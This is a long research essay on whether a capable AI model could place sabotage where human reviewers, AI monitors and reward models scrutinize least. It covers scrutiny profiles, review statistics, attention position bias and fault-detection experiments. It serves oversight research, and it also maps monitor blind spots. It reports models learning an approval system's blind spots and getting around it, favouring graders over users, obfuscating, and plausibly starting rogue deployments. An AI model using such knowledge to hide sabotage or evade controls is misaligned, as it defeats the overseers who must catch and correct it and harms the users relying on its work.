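# Could a capable AI model hide sabotage where its overseers pay least attention?

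## What would it take to hide sabotage where overseers look least?

AI oversight means checking what AI models do. Models now produce far more work than anyone can read closely, so people and checking systems read some parts carefully and skim or skip others. Sabotage here means deliberately harmful work that a model presents as help, not honest mistakes or careless shortcuts. The question is whether a capable model could find out which parts get the least attention and put sabotage there.

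Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rebuild its billing software. The agent works overnight and delivers 4,000 changed lines of code in 60 files, along with a log of the 900 steps it took. An engineer has an hour to review the code, or about one line a second, and no time for the log. A second AI model checks the log for signs of misbehaviour, but its budget is also limited because reading costs money and delays the release. Both approve the work. If one of the 4,000 lines sends some payments to the wrong account, the chance that either checker notices depends partly on how well the line is disguised and where it appears.

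The agent here is a language model with tools. A language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write code and follow instructions. It handles text in tokens, chunks that average a little less than an English word, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the result goes into the context window, and the model writes the next command. The full record of these steps, including tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory.

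Transcripts of AI agents' work can be very long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used AI models to help read them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and something scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model so that behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, without anyone having to tell the model what earned the score.

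### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer is any person or system that checks a model's work. Human reviewers mostly see the finished product. For code, this is usually a pull request, a proposed change that shows the lines added and removed and the author's description. A reviewer may know what the software is for and where mistakes would seriously harm the business, but rarely sees the steps the agent took to produce the change.

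A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions or outputs and flags suspected harm. It may read only one action at a time or the whole trajectory, sometimes including the reasoning the other model wrote for itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding a monitor that follows the trajectory as it unfolds, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

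Large developers also put monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on a model's internal activations, then a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Layering saves money, but it also fixes in advance what gets a close reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's model, Claude, had reached real outside systems. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, to Claude for review. The other 98 percent were checked only for those signs, which was reasonable for that search but would be little use against another kind of fault.

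A reward model scores outputs during training. Developers choose what it receives, which is often just the final answer. If it misses a fault and gives the attempt a high score, training reinforces the behaviour that produced the attempt. The other overseers' misses don't have this effect. When the engineer overlooks a fault, only that fault gets into the billing system.

### The scrutiny profile

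Take a single fault and move it around the agent's work, leaving everything else alone. The chance that an overseer catches it will change. Written as a function of place, that chance is the scrutiny profile:

d(x) = the probability that the overseer catches a fault, given that the fault lies at place x.

"Place" can mean the position in a text (near the start, in the middle or at the end), the file within a code change, the step within a trajectory, or the type of content, such as program code, settings, test data or prose. The engineer might have a d of 0.9 for a wrong sign in the invoice formula and 0.2 for an equally damaging value in a settings file.

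A subtle fault is hard to catch anywhere, so d should be compared between two places using the same kind of fault. The rate of false alarms, meaning flags on harmless work, also has to stay fixed, because an overseer that flags everything has d(x) = 1 everywhere and is useless. Each overseer has its own d, and a saboteur needs a place where d is low for all of them. The engineer never opens the log, so the engineer's d is zero there, while the monitor reads the log but may see little of the finished code.

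Some profiles are uneven by design. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a reviewing agent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where it may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The reviewing agent judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside and ran without review, so d(x) for this one overseer is zero at those 9,280 places. The reviewer saw the remaining 720 actions and denied 7.

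That choice is defensible. The sandbox limits the direct damage an action inside it can do, and Trębacz and colleagues point out that users who tire of constant approval requests switch to a mode with no enforced limits. But writing a harmful line of code into a permitted folder is an action inside the sandbox, so catching it is left to whoever reads the code afterwards.

### Four conditions

A model can hide sabotage in a weakly checked place only if four conditions hold. Scrutiny must be uneven, the model must have learned or be able to infer where scrutiny is weak, it must be able to do effective harm there, and something must move it to act. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Uneven scrutiny falls under opportunity. Knowledge and skill both fall under means, but they are worth separating because the evidence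 for them differs a good deal.

Unevenness is the best supported of the four. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61 percent, though people may have looked at some of these without recording it. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59 percent were reviewed by AI agents alone and 10 percent by humans alone. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' work was reviewed slightly more often (71 percent against 65), but humans alone reviewed only 8 percent of the agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25 percent for human authors.

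Other evidence also gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers are inattentive. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code needed more fixes.

Overseers with limited attention may also triage what they review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a program that predicts which agent-written pull requests will take up the most reviewer time, using cues such as file type and the size of the change. If only 20 percent of the pull requests can be examined, the program's picks include 69 percent of the time-consuming ones. The program doesn't predict harm, but a project that used it to decide what to read would scrutinize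 changes unevenly, depending on their file type and size.

All these figures count reviewing activity. Measuring d(x) itself requires experiments with known faults or facts in known places. In language models, such experiments have shown position bias, a change in performance that depends only on where the relevant material appears.

There is less evidence that a model could know the profile, though the evidence is no longer only theoretical. A model could learn the profile from a reward model's scores. It could also infer it from general knowledge, since its training text includes a lot about how people review code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model working on a long task had learned an approval system's blind spots and got around them. But an approval system gives a model plenty to learn from because it responds to every request immediately, whereas the engineer in the billing case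 responds only once, after the work is over.

Some evidence suggests that models learn about their graders during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models could come to favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, what its actions might reinforce, and in some cases used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. This inference is the most relevant finding here, because a model that can make it might learn part of a reward model's profile without being told. However, nobody has shown that a model has anything like a full map of d(x) for the people and monitors who check its work after training.

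A saboteur must also be able to do harm in the place it chooses. This is hard because overseers tend to look most closely where a fault would matter most, and many places get little review because little can go wrong there. The saboteur needs a place where a fault would do real damage but scrutiny is still low, and the fault then has to pass the automated tests and survive later edits. If a monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, the planning must leave no trace there either.

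Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens its argument about misalignment with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these might be stronger than the company believes. The claim matters because seeing no sabotage is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. It also needs new support for each stronger model, since Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. They call their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it appeared without redactions.

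These assessments also count only severe harm. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. A low-risk verdict therefore doesn't rule out smaller sabotage, such as corrupting a billing system.

There is less direct evidence for motive than for the other conditions. In a risk report on a model then in limited release, Anthropic said it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and rare cases of active obfuscation in earlier versions. It did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. METR was somewhat less reassuring about the agents that four large developers were using internally in February and March 2026. It judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (sets of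 agents running without human knowledge or permission), but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. Starting a rogue deployment differs from planting a fault in delivered work, so METR's judgment applies only partly here.

A model that knows about oversight does not necessarily have a motive for sabotage, and the knowledge may not even change its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about what an overseer is checking can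 evidently affect its behaviour, although the experiment measured performance on safety tests and did not look for hidden faults.

### Two routes to the same place

Harmful faults can gather in weakly checked places without any sabotage. Suppose a model takes shortcuts at random during training, and the reward model detects them better in some places than in others. Shortcuts that it detects lower the score, so training makes them rarer. Shortcuts that it misses don't lower the score, and may raise it if they save work or make the result look more complete. After many rounds, the surviving shortcuts are mostly where d(x) is low. This process, which we can call blind selection, requires only enough training and a reward model that detects faults unevenly. The model being trained needs no motive or knowledge of its overseers, and the resulting faults are shortcuts and mistakes, however much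 damage they do.

The other route is deliberate placement, the only one to which all four conditions apply. A model has an aim its overseers would reject, considers who will check the work and how, and chooses where to put the sabotage accordingly.

Suppose an audit finds that a model's faults cluster where its reward model was least accurate. Deliberate hiding and blind selection both predict this pattern, so the finding can't distinguish between them, and blind selection requires fewer assumptions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzees seemed to compose sentences, but most of the researchers had not ruled out the simpler explanation that the animals made signs more or less at random until they got a treat. The paper also distinguishes capability from propensity, since a model that can scheme when instructed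 to may show no tendency to do so otherwise.

Changing the overseer after training can help distinguish faults left by blind selection from faults placed deliberately. Faults from blind selection should still appear where the training overseer looked least, even after a different overseer takes over. Deliberately placed faults should appear where the current overseer looks least, and should move if the model learns that the next reviewer reads the settings files first. The kind of fault also helps distinguish the two, because blind selection favours faults that save effort or raise the score, whereas sabotage may take extra effort and do nothing for the score.

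Written reasoning would be the most direct evidence of a plan, but its absence does not rule one out. In an October 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR warned that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely for that model.

Real cases may also not fit neatly into any one route. The model that learned an approval system's blind spots was reasoning about a control, which blind selection does not require, but it did so to finish its assigned task. The case is good evidence that a model can acquire the relevant knowledge, though it gives little evidence of a wish to do harm.

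Blind selection is a concern in itself, and it could also make deliberate placement easier, because training that leaves shortcuts in places overseers don't read might also leave a model with habits that could serve a later harmful aim. Developers already guard against blind selection. When Anthropic added a new monitor to some of its reinforcement learning environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. The pilot treats whether training incentivizes models to subvert their controls as a separate question from whether models do so in internal use.

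## Do language models read long texts evenly?

The monitor that reads an agent's log is itself a language model. If it uses the middle of a long text less well than the end, its d(x) dips in the middle, even when it processes every token. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured such a dip in *Lost in the Middle*, and researchers have since tried to explain it and to find out whether newer models still have it. The best models of 2026 show almost no dip in short question-answering tests. In texts full of similar material, drops of 30 points or more still occur, though not always in the middle.

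### How attention works

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose central operation is attention. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, which represents what information would help at this point, a key, which represents what the token has to offer, and a value, which is the content it passes on. The model compares the current token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

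weight of token j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens in view).

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A model runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and stacks them in dozens of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below.

Attention weights have a fixed sum, so each added token leaves less weight for the others. Suppose a monitor has reached the end of a log, and one earlier token matters for its verdict. That token's attention score is 5 higher than those of the other tokens, which all score the same. In a text of n tokens, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 60 percent for 100 tokens, 1.5 percent for 10,000 and 0.015 percent for a million.

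*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves in general that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which this starts to harm performance, and a modest rise in a token's score can delay the harm until the text is much longer. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the lead that a token needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. In the example above, the token needs a lead of 4.6 at 100 tokens and 13.8 at a million to keep half the weight.

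*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the dilution in a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model had to name the one document in its context window that answered a query. It succeeded on 95.8 percent of a set of web search queries with 500 documents, but on only 0.2 percent with 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual heads still gave the right document the top score more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but didn't reach the answer. The test was harsh because the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time.

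*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes two ways to counter dilution. One is to sharpen the scores as the text gets longer. The other is sparse attention, which selects the blocks of text that look relevant and gives the rest no weight. With a version of each, Gollapudi and colleagues raised the 0.2 percent to 20.0 percent, about level with a conventional search system built on the same model (20.2 percent). Sparse attention is a problem for an overseer because, if the selection step doesn't select a block, that attention operation ignores it entirely, even if a full reading would have clearly shown the fault in it.

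Dilution alone would lower the chance of catching a fault equally throughout the text. If the chance drops more in one place, something else must favour some positions over others.

### Why some positions count for more

Researchers have derived three of the proposed causes from the design of the transformer. The evidence for two others comes from experiments.

The first derived cause is the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the second token is half first token and half itself, and the third is an equal mix of all three. All three tokens now contain some of the first token's content, so averaging them again in the next layer gives the first token the most weight. The third token's content then comes 61 percent from the first token, 28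 percent from the second and 11 percent from itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this bias towards the start for deep networks in general.

With attention alone, the tilt would become absolute. As layers pile up, all influence would end up on the first token, and real models don't behave like that. The missing piece is the residual connection: each layer adds its result to what the token already carried instead of replacing it, so the last token's own content can reach the output without going through any averaging. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape from the mask and the residual connections together, before any training. For H layers of equal weighting, the mask's part of the influence at a fraction x of the way through a long text is

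(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With three layers, it gives 10.6 at 1% of the way through the text, 0.24 at the midpoint and close to zero near the end, where the residual connections add a spike on the last token. Chowdhury then measured the influence of each position in a 24-layer network with random weights, and the ranking matched the formula's almost exactly. In the trained version of the network, influence still followed an overall U shape, with extra spikes where one document ended and another began.

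The third derived cause is position encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in the text. One common scheme subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, which directly favours recent tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove, under a regularity assumption, that such encodings shift influence towards the end of the text, and that stronger residual connections do the same. They also compared their theory with trained models in 30 combinations of model and text collection. On a scale from 0 (identical profiles) to 1, the difference between predicted and measured influence averaged 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

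A text's content seems to have little effect on these profiles. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured them in four open models, mostly in windows of only ten words, and found nearly the same curves for scrambled text as for natural text.

These theories describe influence, meaning how much a token affects the model's next prediction, rather than accuracy. A fact in a low-influence position can still decide the answer if its score is high enough, and both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. leave open how influence relates to task performance. The theories therefore give a reason to expect a sag, but no way to work out how deep it will be in a given monitor.

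Attention sinks are one of the two causes supported by experiments. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one even when nothing in view is relevant, and trained models tend to put the surplus on the first token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, according to a measurement cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Adding a small gate that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8 percent.

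It is less clear whether removing the sink makes models read more evenly. In Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments on four tiny models, sinks and position bias varied independently. But when Salvatore, Wang and Zhang disrupted the sinks in their models, the advantage of the start disappeared (*Lost in the Middle*, 2025, which shares its main title with the 2023 study). Both teams used small models and artificial tasks, so the question is still open for large models.

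Salvatore and colleagues mainly studied the other experimental cause, the demands training places on memory. They trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first items, while models that had to recall only the last few items did best on the latest ones. When two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were trained on both tasks at once, their accuracy was U-shaped. A larger model recalled nearly everything, though it also began its recall from both ends of the list.

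If training can make a model weaker on the middle of a long text, more training of the right kind should reduce that weakness. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), a model was at first weak on facts placed 30 to 80 percent of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. It improved considerably on these facts as it trained on more long texts.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

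Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each to a model along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were plausible decoys, which a search system had picked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers varied only the position of the answer passage, which measures d(x) for a fact instead of a fault. With 20 passages, the percentage of correct answers was as follows.

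| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

The paper's best-known curve comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind much everyday use of ChatGPT. It answered 56.1 percent of the questions from memory, without any passages, and did slightly worse when given passages with the answer in tenth place. The results for the other models get less attention. Two of the four models had gaps of under 5 points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat did worst with the answer in fifteenth place. The curve's shape also depended on model size. The smallest Llama-2 model favoured only the end, while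 the two larger ones had the full U-shaped curve, favouring both the start and the end.

In a second test, which bears more directly on monitors, the models received up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of one of them. When the request came only after the list, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent for the worst position of the pair in the list. With the request both before and after the list, it scored 100 percent. The causal mask prevents tokens from drawing on later ones, so a model given the request only at the end must process the list without information about which code is needed. Adding the request at the start made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so it does not solve the problem in general.

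### The same test in October 2026

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the passage test with newer models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*). They used 500 questions per language. Each question came with 20 passages, and the answer was in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They subtracted the accuracy at the worst position from the accuracy at the best, so a model that was equally accurate at every position would score zero.

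Averaged over the languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap halved to 4.1 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and then stayed roughly flat. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, also averaged 4.1. Li and colleagues credit size for most of the improvement, but their figures support that only at the small end of the range. Most of the curves were still U-shaped, though much shallower.

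Some of the remaining unevenness may be due to chance. If a model that read equally well at every position, with 70 percent accuracy, were tested on five separate samples of 500 questions, its best and worst scores would differ by nearly 5 points on average. Li and colleagues used the same 500 questions at every position, which removes much of this noise but probably not all. A gap of 2.2 points is 11 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

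Models that reason before answering did better still. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had flatter curves with reasoning switched on, and Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias. They also looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38 percent of these cases, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 28 percent it had cited passages but missed the most relevant one. So some of the gain came from better use of passages the model had already found, which need not mean that it read more evenly.

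### How far this reassures

These are good results for a monitor that answers questions about short texts. An agent's log differs from such texts in several ways, most obviously in length. In the 2023 version of the test, 20 passages came to about 3,000 tokens, and the newer version, which copied its layout, was probably similar in length. Many of the transcripts that METR had to read after the agent swarm's hack were millions of tokens long.

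The question also contained clues to the right passage. A passage that answers "Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics?" will probably mention a Nobel Prize, and attention can match the two mentions. A monitor looking for sabotage has no such description of its target. Li and colleagues made the matching even easier by choosing the other 19 passages at random, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly used close decoys. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from that change.

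Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models on school maths problems, each placed at the end or in the middle of a text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They varied the rest of the text, using unrelated prose, other maths problems with worked solutions, or other maths problems without answers. The table shows how many points four recent models lost or gained when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

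| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems per position, so the small ones mean little. The large ones are hard to attribute to chance, and all but one come from the shorter texts. For these models, what surrounded the problem mattered more than the length of the text. This effect was even stronger in an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash. In 64,000 tokens of solved problems, its accuracy fell from 96 percent when the problem was at the end to 8 percent when it was in the middle. In unrelated prose of the same length, its accuracy did not drop.

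DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in both studies, and here it ran with reasoning on. Reasoning made its curve nearly flat among random passages, but a 32-point drop remained among look-alike problems, so the immunity that Li and colleagues describe depends at least as much on their task as on the model.

Zhang and colleagues concede that these drops may come from confusion between similar items rather than from position itself. Among the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, against 22 percent at the end, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. When the researchers put a second copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token texts, accuracy returned to within 4 points of normal in all nine models, which fits either explanation. The distinction may not matter much for a monitor, because an agent's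 log contains hundreds of similar commands with similar results and is closer to a list of maths problems than to 20 random passages from an encyclopedia.

### At hundreds of thousands of tokens

Developers now sell models with context windows of a million tokens, and the usual test at that length is MRCR v2. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes it, the model receives a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it must reproduce one particular response. The hard version has eight identical requests, so this test also includes look-alikes.

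Scores on long-context tests vary widely between models. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), from March, lists 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million, and 24.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at a million. CodingFleet (2026), a vendor's blog and therefore a weaker source, lists 74.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, less than half the previous version's score. AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026), a leaderboard from September, lists 98.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Developers have released newer models since.

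These scores are averages over all positions, and only a very high average rules out large differences between positions. Suppose the requested responses are spread evenly over ten stretches of the conversation. If the average is 98.5 percent, the model must score at least 85 percent in its worst stretch. If the average is 36.6 percent, the model could be nearly perfect in three stretches and nearly useless in the other seven, or it could score the same in all ten.

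Some researchers have measured how accuracy varies with position in long texts, mostly with older or smaller models, and their results differ. The studies that found even accuracy used questions that each pointed to exactly one item in the text. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no dip in accuracy when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions near its limit of about a million tokens. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no dip through 97.5 percent of a Claude model's context window, for facts about drugs where each query had a single possible match.

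*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the U-shaped curve faded once a text filled more than half of a model's context window. Accuracy then improved the closer the information was to the end. The same model can therefore be weakest in the middle of a short log and at the start of a long one. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) found a similar rise towards the end in a diffusion language model, which refines its whole answer in several passes instead of writing it token by token.

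The task can even reverse the pattern. In *MGAL* (2026), most models did worst in the middle of a text when working with single words or whole paragraphs, but best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence. The paper attributes that peak to shallow cues such as overlapping words, not to better reading. Li and colleagues also found a different pattern when models chose among four answer options instead of reading passages: accuracy was generally highest when the right option came first. GPT-5.2, whose accuracy was even across passage positions, had a gap of 20.8 points between option positions in Chinese.

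A saboteur therefore couldn't rely on hiding a fault in the middle of a log. The weak spot depends on the monitor, its task, the length of the log and the surrounding text, and the monitor may catch the fault even there. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* points out that models may still use text in the middle, even when it is hard for them to use.

An overseer can't look up how well a model reads each part of a long text. Zhang and colleagues checked 11 popular long-context benchmarks and found none that controls position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. They also checked the main results tables for four recent flagship models. All four featured coding and agent benchmarks, but none included any of the seven long-context test families they were tracking. A company that wants to know where its monitor reads badly has to measure that itself, on logs like its own. A model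 that wanted to know would also need a source other than the published scores.

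## Do AI reviewers find faults wherever they lie?

Most tests of long-text reading tell the model what to look for, but a monitor has to decide whether anything is wrong with an agent's work. Models score much lower at finding faults than at finding facts. When researchers placed the same flaw at different points in code files, models were worst at detecting it at the end, rather than in the middle.

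### Why a fault is harder to find than a fact

Many faults involve more than one line. In the rebuilt billing software, one file might store prices in cents while another, 2,000 lines further on, adds them to a total in euros. Each line is fine on its own, so a reviewer sees the fault only by connecting them. Other faults are omissions, such as a missing check that a refund is no larger than the original payment. No token in the text represents the missing check, so the reviewer has to know that it belongs there.

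A monitor must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. A model answering a factual question can choose the best-fitting passage, because some passage usually contains the answer. But a monitor that always reported the most suspicious step in a log would raise a false alarm on every harmless log.

Even a low error rate per step adds up. If a monitor judges each of the agent's 900 steps separately and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise nine false alarms on average in a harmless log. To raise none in 90 percent of harmless logs, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 8,500, assuming its errors are independent. A monitor that reluctant to flag steps will also miss real faults that look only slightly odd.

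### Moving one flaw through a file

*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested whether models can find security flaws in whole files of code. The researchers collected 794 files with a known flaw from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, along with the repaired version of each. The flaws were of three common types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, SQL injection lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, and path traversal lets a request reach files outside the permitted folder.

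Six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, read the files. The prompt included the type of flaw, and the models had to identify the faulty line, which made their task easier than a monitor's. A model got credit only if it quoted a line that the repair had changed.

GPT-4 Turbo found 60 percent of the path traversal flaws, more than any other model, but no model found more than 31 percent of the cross-site scripting flaws. False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-4 Turbo's other results imply that it also reported a flaw in about 100 of the 105 repaired files. It was nearly useless for telling whether a file had a flaw, although when a file did have one, it often pointed to the right line.

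All six models were less likely to find a flaw if it was deep in a file or if the file was long. These two effects are hard to separate in real code, since only a long file has room for a flaw 20,000 characters in. Sovrano and colleagues therefore took 15 of the flaws, five of each type, and moved each one in steps of 500 characters through files of four sizes, from 4,000 to 25,000 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other code from the same project. Every model read every version five times.

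Detection again fell with both file size and the flaw's position, and more steeply with position. In the largest files, the models mostly found flaws near the beginning and missed those near the end. A file of 25,000 characters is about 7,000 tokens, which nearly fills Llama 3's 8,000-token context window but takes up only a small fraction of GPT-4o's 128,000. Both models showed the drop, so a nearly full context window can't be the whole explanation.

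In the smaller files, the lines that the models wrongly blamed were spread fairly evenly, but in the larger ones they clustered near the start. Most of the real flaws in the collection also lie in the first 10,000 characters of their files, partly because most of the files are short. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from similar code to expect flaws early on. If so, this bias comes from the training data rather than from the design of the transformer.

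Fifteen flaws are a small sample, the models are old, and moving a function can stop the code from running. The experiment is good evidence that d(x) can have a different shape for faults than for facts, but it provides little evidence of where a 2026 monitor is weakest.

### Reading in smaller pieces

As a simple remedy, the same researchers cut the files into pieces of 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters and had the models check one piece at a time. With the best size for each model and type of flaw, the detection rate rose by more than 37 percent on average, in relative terms. GPT-4o, for example, found 65 percent of the SQL injection flaws, up from 51 percent.

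Some of the gain probably comes from extra guesses rather than better reading. A model given the whole file could name only one line. Splitting a typical file with a cross-site scripting flaw into 500-character pieces let the model name a line in each of about 18 pieces, which would help it find more flaws even if it read no more carefully. Choosing the best of four piece sizes afterwards also inflates the gain.

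Splitting also increased false alarms, mostly because the pieces lacked context. A database query that contains a user's input looks dangerous if the lines that make the input safe are in another piece. Splitting can also hide faults. If the cents and the euros in the billing software end up in different pieces, neither piece looks wrong. Splitting can even out scrutiny within a file, but it weakens scrutiny of anything that depends on two distant parts. For path traversal, the two GPT-4 models did best with the largest pieces.

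### How much a monitor could see

A monitor can score low because it read the record badly or because the record didn't contain enough information. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses a mathematical bound to distinguish the two. The monitors in this study check an assistant that serves many customers. Each monitor reads an exchange in which a customer asks for a personal detail and the assistant supplies one, then approves or blocks it. In the harmful exchanges, the detail belongs to another customer.

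Xu scores the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of harmless exchanges they approve. Blocking everything gives 50 percent, and so do approving everything and tossing a coin. The best possible score depends on how much harmful and harmless records differ:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance between records of harmful exchanges and records of harmless ones. It is 0 if every record is equally likely to come from either kind of exchange, and 1 if no record could come from both.

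The proof is short. Whatever a monitor does, there is some set of records A that it approves. Write P₀(A) for the chance that a harmless record falls in A, and P₁(A) for the chance that a harmful one does. The monitor then blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the leaks, so

balanced accuracy = 1/2 [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

TV is by definition the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all sets A, which gives the bound. A randomized monitor only chooses among such sets at random, so it can't do better.

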